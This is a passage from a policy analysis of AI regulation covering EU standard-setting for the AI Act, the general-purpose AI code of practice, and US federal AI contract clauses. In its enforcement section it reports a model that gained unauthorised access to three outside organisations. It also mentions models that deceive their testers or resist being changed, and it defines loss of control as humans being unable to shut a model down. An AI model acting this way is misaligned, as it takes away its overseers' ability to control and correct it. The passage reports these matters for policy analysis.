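- Article 43, on conformity assessment, the testing or certification that shows a product meets the rules.

The list in the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman starts at Article 10. The omission of Article 9, on risk management, is probably a mistake, because a recital in the Commission's amended request names Articles 9 to 15 and JTC 21 is writing a risk management standard.

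The list does not cover the dangers California legislated about, which are that a general-purpose model could help someone make a weapon or escape its developer's control. Some members of JTC 21 may worry about these dangers, but the committee's mandate gives them no obvious place to address them in a standard.

### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and under their code of conduct participants must not reveal who else took part or whom they represent. The best-known estimate of the shares of companies, officials, academics, unions and civil society groups on the committee therefore relies mainly on LinkedIn. Corporate Europe Observatory searched the site for people who mentioned the committee, added others whose colleagues had posted about their involvement, and found a few more through speaker profiles and similar pages. By early 2025 it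 had 143 names.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together make up 55 percent. More than half of the corporate representatives work for European firms, usually one person per firm. American companies supply nearly a quarter, and a few of them send several people each. The researchers found four current Microsoft employees and four from IBM. All four representatives of Chinese companies worked for Huawei.

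The count relies on what people wrote about themselves, and the researchers couldn't confirm every name. The Commission put the true membership at more than 200. If it were exactly 200, the business share could be anywhere from 39 percent, if none of the 57 missing people came from business, to about 68 percent, if all of them did. The sample may also lean towards business, because a consultant can win clients by mentioning the committee and a civil servant gains very little. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect some kinds of member to advertise their role more than others, but this seems doubtful.

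Official figures don't settle whether industry supplies most of the committee's experts, because the European Commission has given two different answers. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (January 2025), the Commission acknowledged that industry still made up the majority. Thirteen months later, in its reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness had sent out in March 2025. According to that survey, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together supply more than half of the experts.

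The two answers may differ because the membership changed or because the people who answered the questionnaire were not typical. "Independents" could also include self-employed consultants, whom Corporate Europe Observatory would have counted on the business side. The Commission did not give the number of replies or each group's share, and CEN-CENELEC keeps the results on a platform that requires a login. In the same reply, the Commission said it holds no official statistics on the question.

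Some national standards bodies do publish their membership, which gives firmer evidence. Each body runs a "mirror committee" that settles the national position on JTC 21's drafts, and the national delegations cast the votes. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's analysis, industry makes up more than half of the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Civil society makes up 4 percent of the French committee and two of the 89 members of the British one. Multinationals can join several committees at once through their branch offices or, according to the group's sources, by paying a consultant in countries where they have no office. One expert described people from seven countries voicing similar opinions until "you realise they all have the same line manager".

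Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. This gives them less power than it may appear to, because delegation heads must present the position their national committee agreed on. However, one member pointed out that a delegate can support a position half-heartedly or ask a question at the right moment.

Attending a committee is also different from drafting its standards. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the subject and at most five write the text. If that is typical, whether business accounts for 45 or 55 percent of the listed participants matters less than who can afford to do the writing.

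EU law tries to correct the imbalance in standard-setting by giving four organisations a right to take part, and the Commission pays them to do so. They represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions, but none of them has a vote. The annual grants, which cover all products and not just AI, are about €1.37 million for the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). Natalia Giorgi, an ETUC representative, told Corporate Europe Observatory that attending the meetings while collecting everyone's feedback is a full-time job.

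These groups do have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, chairs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in every working group. ETUC has led the task group on inclusiveness since January 2023. The task group's public newsletter, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), reached its twelfth edition that December and had about 500 subscribers around then. The Commission says far more experts in law and fundamental rights take part than in other product-safety work, but committees on toys or lifts seldom needed any.

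The Commission defends industry's role on the grounds that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes technical skill, and that companies will be the main users of the result. Both points are fair, but neither explains why the public may not know which companies take part.

### Two judgments and an Ombudsman's inquiry

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has ruled that harmonised standards are more than advice, so it matters more who sits on the private committees that write them.

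In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued a supplier over crushed stone that damaged a building. The Irish courts asked the Court of Justice what a European standard for such stone meant. The court agreed to interpret the standard because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body writes it. The judges emphasised the Commission's control of the process, which they described as "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work followed by a check of the final draft.

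In *Public.Resource.Org* (March 2024), two non-profit groups challenged the Commission's refusal to give them copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission had cited the commercial interests of the bodies that sell the standards. The court held that an overriding public interest required disclosure, because people must be able to consult the law that applies to them.

Corporate Europe Observatory used both judgments in a complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. She has no authority over CEN or CENELEC, so the complaint (2025/1974/MIK, July 2025) concerned the Commission's supervision of them. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to disclose their clients, make the minutes and working documents public, and do more to balance the interests on the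 committee. The Commission already applies similar rules to the expert groups that advise it on new laws.

Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she singled out a sentence from the January 2025 response, in which officials had denied responsibility for what the standards bodies produce "or the way in which they produce it". She found this hard to reconcile with the case law. In its reply, the Commission instead accepted a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, but it still left the technical content to the standards bodies.

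The Commission conceded less on access to documents. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory requested the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, along with the agendas and minutes of the working group that handles risk and quality management. The Commission answered that it doesn't receive the agendas and minutes directly, and that it neither holds nor can see any document showing the experts' affiliations. It told Anjinho that CEN-CENELEC's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert.

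The Commission's statement may be accurate under the law on access to documents, but it tells the public little about what officials know. Seven Commission officials have registered as observers on JTC 21, and five from one unit of the Commission's AI Office can log in to the committee's folders. According to the January 2025 response, after each meeting CEN-CENELEC uploads the minutes, which name those present, to the platform that hosts those folders. Officials could therefore read the minutes without the Commission holding a copy, and those who attend the meetings presumably know where many of the other participants work.

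The Commission also argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. On that reading, the right of access from *Public.Resource.Org* does not extend to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, and the Commission must withhold them to protect CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. In her second letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (April 2026), Anjinho pointed out that the court had taken no position on such documents. In practice, the Commission's reading means that the public can never see the full record of how a rule was made, and gets free access to the rule itself only once the text is settled.

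Anyone can comment on a draft standard, but only during the public enquiry. DIN (2026) sells the German and English draft on quality management from €149.80.

The Commission did not apply its expert-group rules because they require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that makes AI systems. This is a strong argument against banning conflicts of interest, but not against publishing affiliations, since an expert from Microsoft can disclose that affiliation and still attend. France, Britain and the Netherlands publish membership information for their national committees, and companies still join them. The Commission also objected that it would first have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN-CENELEC's business model. That objection is harder to judge from outside, though the bodies earn money by selling standards, not membership lists.

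Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. In her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of their work before approving it, and is trying to involve civil society more. She also encouraged the Commission to press the bodies for more openness and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the result under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), which emphasizes the suggestions over the finding. The decision leaves open whether business dominates JTC 21, because she could rule only on the Commission's supervision of the standards bodies.

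### Two meanings of risk

The forum's habits affect a draft most clearly in its use of the word "risk". In the AI Act, risk combines the probability and severity of harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO 31000, ISO's general guideline on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the objectives of the organisation managing the risk.

Suppose a company sells exam-marking software that gives unfairly low marks to pupils who write in a second language. The AI Act defines the risk as the harm to the pupils, while the ISO definition covers the possible damage to the company, such as lawsuits or lost contracts. The company may weigh that damage against the profit from selling early. An expert who works on both European and international AI standards told Corporate Europe Observatory that the ISO definition would have let firms balance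 profit against human rights.

The ISO definition had an advantage because CEN and CENELEC have agreements with ISO and IEC that give priority to international standards where these meet European needs. By the end of 2023, CEN had adopted 35 percent of its standards directly from ISO, and CENELEC 81 percent from IEC. More than a third of JTC 21's projects closely resembled ISO and IEC work. A Huawei executive chaired SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, and Corporate Europe Observatory's sources described its membership as almost entirely large technology companies. The same expert recalled that nobody in SC 42 had challenged the definition until the question came up in JTC 21, where the text would support a law.

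American technology companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management system standard published in December 2023, for the quality management requirements in Article 17. The Microsoft employee who had edited the standard for SC 42 was also JTC 21's editor on the subject. Opponents objected that it dealt with an organisation and its processes, while the Act deals with products. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, citing "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the aims of the two systems. The AI Office had signalled this decision in May 2024, according to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by adamleonsmith on the draft that replaced ISO/IEC 42001.

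JTC 21 then went through the ISO text line by line and departed from it only where the Act required. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the dispute delayed the committee's work by more than a year.

The companies with the most staff involved lost on an important point. They had the advantage of having written the starting text, and they nearly made it the European standard. The Commission could stop them because a standard it won't cite brings no presumption of conformity, which leaves companies little reason to buy it. An industry majority can therefore delay a harmonised standard or shape the parts that officials don't notice, but it can't easily overcome their objections. I expect the bias to survive mainly in technical choices that the Commission's lawyers don't think to question.

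### Fundamental rights in a product-safety format

Before the AI Act, harmonised standards dealt with physical hazards. Two laboratories that time how long a toy burns, for example, will get roughly the same answer. The Act is the first EU law to use harmonised standards as evidence that a product respects fundamental rights, as Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris observed in work that Corporate Europe Observatory cites.

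Risks to rights are harder to test. Article 9 requires the risks that remain after a provider has taken precautions to be "acceptable", but the Act gives no figure. An engineer can measure the gap in marks that the exam software produces between two groups of pupils, but courts have usually decided case by case how large a gap the law tolerates, after hearing the reasons for the gap.

The Commission's criteria for reviewing standards make it difficult for a committee to decide how large a gap in performance between groups is acceptable. Reviewers use a checklist that CEN-CENELEC and the European Commission agreed on for product standards in general. It says a standard should avoid interpreting the law, leave no room for arbitrary choices, and contain tests that others can reproduce. A committee that set an acceptable gap would be close to interpreting the law, and one that set none would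 leave the choice to the provider. A list of steps, such as checking the data for under-represented groups and recording the response, satisfies the checklist more easily.

Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, acknowledged that standards bodies often concentrate on process more than outcome, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, warned that a company could complete every step and the harm could remain. Both spoke before the drafts were final, so their remarks describe a tendency, not the finished texts. A required process leaves records that a regulator or claimant can use, but completing it does not show that the system is fair.

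### Missed deadlines and postponed duties

The Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together.

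European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The Commission had allowed less than two for the AI standards, on a subject with few precedents, while legislators were still changing the Act. These conditions are enough to explain the delay. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of delaying the work on purpose because they preferred to settle matters at ISO, but nobody has produced evidence of a plan.

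In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took what they called an exceptional decision to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the working groups would then see the drafts "for information and final comments" before a public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the national bodies could skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next version of the standard. The boards aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

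One objection is that this narrowed the process at the point where outsiders had the most influence. Consumer and union groups have no vote, so they depend on persuading people in the working groups while the text is still open. If a union spots a serious gap during the enquiry, the Commission may now cite the standard with the gap still in it. Choosing experts who were already active also favours organisations that could pay someone to take part. CEN and CENELEC answer that they consulted the four funded organisations and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. They also had a reasonable case for hurrying, because without standards, companies, especially smaller ones, would have had to guess what the Act required.

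The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and dated 8 July 2026, then postponed the duties for systems in the listed sensitive areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The missing standards were one of the official reasons. A committee with no power to amend the Act thus contributed to delays of sixteen months and a year, during which people whom a high-risk system treats unfairly can't rely on these duties.

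### Where the standards stand

One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed the process. It was published in July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first in support of the Act. ANEC's experts worked on it from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

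The quality management standard creates a presumption of conformity only with Article 17. A provider can now use a cited standard to show that it has the right procedures for building AI systems, but not to show that a particular system is accurate or open to human control. The quality management draft was finished before the product standards, even though the ISO dispute delayed it by more than a year. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that committees find procedures easier to agree on.

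The other standards were still in development on 21 October 2026, three weeks into the quarter in which CEN and CENELEC had hoped to have them ready. They cover risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment, and a separate draft covers bias.

That same month the Commission proposed to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. It would set clearer deadlines, use interim texts more often, clarify when it may issue common specifications, and let other standards organisations contribute. Depending on the conditions legislators attach, the last change could bring in industry consortia that have no duty to include unions or consumers.

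The Commission has not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose AI models. It directs their developers to a code of practice, which does not give them a presumption of conformity.

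## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI models

The code of practice for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, came from a different forum. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, appointed thirteen outside experts to write it, and they finished in nine months.

Every provider of a general-purpose model has duties on documentation and copyright. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The work these duties involve depends on which risks count as systemic, a question legislators left partly to the code's drafters.

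### Thirteen experts and a thousand stakeholders

The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests. Most were academics, and the drafts list them by name. Yoshua Bengio, who had supported California's vetoed bill, led the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on companies' internal governance.

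The work ran to a tight timetable:

- In September 2024 a public consultation closed with 427 submissions.
- In November 2024 the chairs published a first draft and received 354 submissions on it.
- On 19 December 2024 they published a second draft, with comments due by 15 January.
- In March 2025 they published a third, with comments due by the end of that month.
- On 10 July 2025 the Commission published the final code, ten weeks after the Act's deadline and about three weeks before the duties took effect.

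More than 1,000 participants from industry, academia and civil society took part, according to Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. They could attend working group meetings and comment on each draft through a survey. The drafts were public, and in December the chairs added notes explaining what they had changed and why.

Besides the survey, the chairs held separate workshops for model developers. Tech Policy Press objected that the leading American companies also got bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Talking to developers separately has a practical justification, since few other people know whether a proposed test can be run during training. But if only developers saw the newest text, everyone else may have been commenting on wording that had already changed. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported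 that the campaign groups LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in June 2025 about conflicts of interest in the drafting.

### Which risks a developer must assess

The list of systemic risks changed with every draft, and discrimination moved the most.

| Version | Risks that every signatory must treat as systemic | Status of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
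| November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Mandatory |
| December 2024 | Cyber offence; the same weapons; loss of human oversight, now including automated AI research; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory |
| March 2025 | A list without discrimination | Optional |
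| July 2025 | The same weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Each company considers it and decides whether it is systemic |

In *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) defined the discrimination risk as "Large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies". They also asked readers what makes a risk systemic and how the code should deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

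The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published in December, set out criteria for choosing which risks to list. The chairs took some from the Act, such as whether a risk is "specific to high-impact capabilities". The more practical criteria were whether major international reports recognised the risk, whether a model developer could assess it, and whether anyone had shown how. Discrimination stayed on the list, though that entry no longer covered deliberate misuse. Privacy, child abuse material and intimate images went on a second list of risks that companies only had to consider.

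In a note in the same draft, the AI Office warned that the list of risks might belong in its own guidelines, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that don't sign the code.

In March the chairs made discrimination one of the optional risks. The digital rights group CDT criticised them for this in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), because the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before its articles) name harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk.

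The final text, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, takes a middle position with two tracks. Signatories must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model";
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" of large populations or important decision-makers.

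For other risks, a company draws up a list of possibilities from examples that include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and child sexual abuse material. It then decides which are systemic. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale.

Suppose a chatbot gives worse advice to people who write in a regional dialect. Its developer has to include non-discrimination in its list of candidate risks. But if older, weaker models did the same, the developer can conclude that the problem isn't specific to advanced capabilities and assess it no further. It can't exclude cyberattacks this way, because they are one of the code's four mandatory risks. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the result a compromise and notes that the four mandatory risks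 barely mention fundamental rights outside the passage on manipulation.

Once a company has identified a systemic risk, the code is fairly strict. The company must test the model, set levels of risk in advance, and develop or release the model only if the risk is acceptable. It must send the AI Office a report before release and, with some exceptions, give independent evaluators free access afterwards. The code therefore includes a duty to hold back dangerous models, which California's governor vetoed in his state. However, the company itself defines "acceptable", though it must justify its definition to the AI Office.

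Three of the four mandatory risks closely match SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, although the code sets no minimum number of casualties. The fourth, harmful manipulation, has no counterpart in that definition.

### The dispute over the March draft

The sharpest objection came from people who had negotiated the Act. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) complained to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, that assessing many risks to rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary". Brando Benifei led the Parliament's work on the Act, and Carme Artigas represented the member states. The other six signatories were current and former members of the Parliament from four political groups, including the centre-right.

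They argued that the chairs had confused which models the rules cover with which risks providers must assess. Capabilities help decide which models are covered, but the provider of a covered model must assess every systemic risk it poses, and the Act's definition of systemic risk lists effects on fundamental rights alongside effects on health and security. They also argued, on constitutional grounds, that a code of practice cannot narrow the essential rules of a law, because only legislators may settle them. In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a group of organisations made a similar complaint about rights, child abuse material and intimate images.

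The chairs read the definition differently. In the statement published with the final code, they said the "core component" of systemic risk is that it is specific to capabilities at or beyond those of the most advanced models. On this reading, capability determines which risks count as systemic as well as which models the rules cover. They also said they had written the chapter for only 5 to 15 companies, and urged the Commission to raise the computing threshold before it covered hundreds of models.

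Both readings have support in the Act. The definition supports the chairs' reading because it requires a risk to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities, and a weak model can discriminate as badly as a strong one if enough banks use it to sort loan applications. The chairs' reading also has a practical advantage, since a developer can test whether a model helps with nerve agents without knowing who its customers are, whereas illegal discrimination depends heavily on what a customer does with the model. But it is hard to see why legislators would name bias in the recitals if they meant to exclude it. I find the negotiators' reading somewhat more natural, though a court would look at the text they passed, not at what they later said they meant.

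Companies objected to the burden. Meta called the December draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper filed in the German parliament's lobby register, called the code's rules "overly prescriptive" and possibly dangerous. Kroet (2025) reported at the end of April, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that the US government's mission to the EU had also written to the Commission to oppose the code.

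The number of commitments for models with systemic risk fell from 19 in December to 16 in March and ten in July. Part of the decrease comes from merging several steps of risk assessment in the final code. But a separate commitment on protecting whistleblowers was also removed, and the chairs asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel. Members of the Parliament complained about last-minute removals from the final text, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Virkkunen defended the code as "Co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs".

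### Who signed

By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM from the United States, and Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha from Europe. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. The big Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

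A company that doesn't sign the code must still obey the Act, but it loses a simpler way of proving that it does and some goodwill from the regulator. Signing helps a company less than following a harmonised standard would, because adherence to the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*.

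A company therefore loses relatively little by refusing to sign, but refusals would have harmed the Commission a lot. The code was aimed at only 5 to 15 companies, so if a few of the largest had refused, it could have covered almost none of the companies that mattered. The drafters therefore needed the developers' signatures, even though the developers had no vote.

### Drafting experts compared with standards committees

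The forum explains much of the difference in speed. Thirteen people with a deadline can settle a text without a vote of national delegations, while JTC 21 needed more than three years from the Commission's first request to its first finished standard. The code is also less precise. Its measures are often described as "appropriate" or "state-of-the-art", where a standard should contain tests that others can repeat. The experts saved some time by leaving questions of interpretation for later. In October 2026, more than a year after the code came out, the European Commission was still working out, in *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), how companies should read the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for risk.

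The forum also made the drafting open, at least until the final months, because the chairs did not sell drafts and no rule barred naming participants. But the signatories have since set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the code consistently. This moves the discussion away from the civil society groups that commented on the drafts.

The two forums drew on different kinds of expertise. The thirteen people who wrote the code included leading researchers on the dangers of advanced AI, and they wrote in detail about models that deceive their testers or resist being changed. Company staff and consultants make up perhaps half of JTC 21, and its experts know more about quality procedures. Expertise does not fully explain the code's focus on catastrophe, because its writers twice put discrimination on the mandatory list.

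Most of the difference in the risks covered comes from the Act itself. Legislators tied the standards to areas such as education and policing, where unfair treatment is an obvious danger, and tied the code to the most capable models. JTC 21 would probably have written about weapons and hacking too if it had been given the articles on those models.

The Act's definition of systemic risk was the same in December and in March, so it doesn't explain why discrimination moved. Lobbying is one possible explanation. Meta attacked the December draft in early 2025, shortly before the change, although the quoted passages concern the burden in general and not discrimination. Legal advice is another, since the AI Office advised the chairs throughout and they later mentioned "challenging legal constraints". The public drafts don't show which mattered more. But the drafting process depended on the consent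 of a handful of companies and gave them private meetings, which would have made it easier to drop a duty they disliked.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff that summer (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The chairs had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit.

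On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. They went to more than 30 providers, according to the Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (Huxiu, 2026). Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The AI Office also opened a complaint form and a whistleblower channel, which partly answers the chairs' request.

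In October the AI Office sent more pointed questions to OpenAI, about the break-in at Hugging Face, and to Anthropic, about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It had found that the documents both companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and OpenAI's models were still in testing. But the Act also requires providers to address systemic risks from "the development" of a model, as well as from its sale or use. The code, which both companies signed, also covers development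 before release.

Europe's rules, unlike California's, cover loss of control whether or not anyone is hurt. It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that is not yet on sale, and the code can't settle this because a voluntary document cannot extend the law. To fine OpenAI over the break-in, the AI Office would first have to show that the Act applies to a model still in testing.

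## US government contract terms for AI

The European code of practice depended on a handful of developers agreeing to sign it. Government contracts also require the vendor's agreement, but US federal agencies have bargaining power because they buy a great deal of software.

### How a purchasing condition becomes a rule

A federal purchasing condition usually begins with a president's order or an act of Congress about what agencies may buy. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, turns it into a memorandum to agency heads. An agency then writes a standard clause, which its contracting officers put into contracts. The condition binds a company only when the company signs a contract containing that clause.

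The General Services Administration (GSA) is the most important agency for everyday civilian purchases. It runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of approved suppliers and prices from which other agencies order. When GSA changes the catalogue's terms, it sends its suppliers a "mass modification". The law firm Bradley (2026) expected suppliers to get 60 days to accept GSA's new AI clause or risk losing their contracts. Few small suppliers could hope to negotiate the clause.

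The public has weaker rights to comment on these terms than on ordinary regulations. The general US rulemaking law requires agencies to publish drafts and consider comments, but it exempts matters relating to public contracts. A separate procurement law normally requires agencies to give the public at least 30 days to comment on purchasing rules that would significantly affect contractors, and to wait 60 days before those rules take effect.

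An agency can also issue a class deviation, which lets its contracting officers depart from the published regulations across a group of contracts before formal rulemaking is finished. In an April memo, GSA (2026) told its staff that such changes apply to new contracts from their effective date. Officers may use them earlier and decide whether existing contracts need them.

A contract binds the prime contractor, the company that signs it, but a clause can also make that company answer for its suppliers. Baker Botts, another law firm, gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and gets the underlying model from an AI developer. Under GSA's first draft, the small company would have vouched for the developer's compliance with every provision, although it had accepted the developer's terms by clicking a box and couldn't change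 them. The developer would then have had to adapt its product for a customer it had never dealt with or risk losing the small company's business.

### The draft of 6 March 2026

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was a nine-page draft clause, numbered GSAR 552.239-7001, for GSA contracts that involve AI. These were its main terms:

- The government would receive an irrevocable licence to use the AI system, for the length of the contract, "for any lawful Government purpose".
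- The clause would override any conflicting terms or policies of the contractor or of the company behind the AI.
- The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a supplier's discretionary policies.
- Contractors could use only American AI, with no component that a foreign entity had made or controlled.
- The government would own whatever its staff typed into the system and whatever came out. Suppliers could not train models on this data, had to restrict human access to it, and had to delete it when the contract ended.
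- Suppliers had to report a confirmed or suspected security incident to the federal cybersecurity agency within 72 hours, with daily updates until they had resolved it.
- Contractors had to make "commercial efforts" to keep the system truthful and politically neutral, without favouring "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion".

The ban on refusals would have affected only some of a model's safeguards. Developers train some refusals into the model and add others as filters that check requests and answers while the model runs. The draft did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights, so trained-in refusals could stay. But Gibson Dunn (2026) read the draft as limiting any filters that went beyond what the law requires. Under that reading, if an agency wanted a model to sort thousands of people by the political opinions in their public posts, the developer could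 not have used a filter to block the request unless it was illegal, even if the developer's terms forbade profiling.

The same draft required contractors to tell the government within seven days if a change to the service materially weakened its safety guardrails. GSA evidently valued guardrails but didn't want suppliers to decide when they applied.

The reporting duty was narrower than it looks because GSA took its definition of an incident from a 2014 information security law, which is mainly about stolen data and compromised systems. A chatbot giving thousands of veterans wrong advice about their pensions would probably not have counted as an incident.

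GSA reserved the right to test systems at any time for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", using benchmarks it did not have to disclose. If an agency ended a contract for cause because a system broke the neutrality principles, the contractor would owe the reasonable costs of removing the system. Contractors also had to declare whether they had modified a system to comply with rules other than the federal government's, presumably including the EU's AI Act.

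### Two rounds of objections

GSA released the draft as advance notice of a change to its catalogue, not through the usual notice-and-comment process, as Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) pointed out. GSA first gave suppliers two weeks to respond, until 20 March, then extended the period to four weeks, until 3 April. In its notice, GSA (2026) promised to consider all relevant comments but not to issue a formal response.

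Most of the published objections came from companies that sell to the government and from their lawyers. PSC (2026), an association of contractors, warned that the draft could limit agencies' access to commercial AI and did not fit OMB's own guidance. CGP (2026), a coalition of suppliers, wanted the clause to cover only AI that makes decisions or directly produces the work the government is paying for, which would exclude a word processor with an AI feature.

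GSA rewrote the clause and published *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 17 June, with comments open until 3 August. It also held a public listening session in July.

Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) reports that GSA's revised draft removed the licence for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals. The government could use a system only for the purposes set out in the contract. Contractors would no longer have to avoid foreign AI altogether, but would have to "maximize" their use of models under American control. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that contractors would not have to reveal source code, model weights or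 trade secrets, and would get written notice and a chance to fix a problem before having to pay for a system's removal.

GSA relaxed the licence terms but tightened the neutrality terms. Although it dropped diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of dogma, it also dropped the words "commercial efforts", so a contractor would have to ensure compliance, not just try to comply. An executive order of July 2025 had told agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". No such order required the licence, so GSA had much more room to retreat on it.

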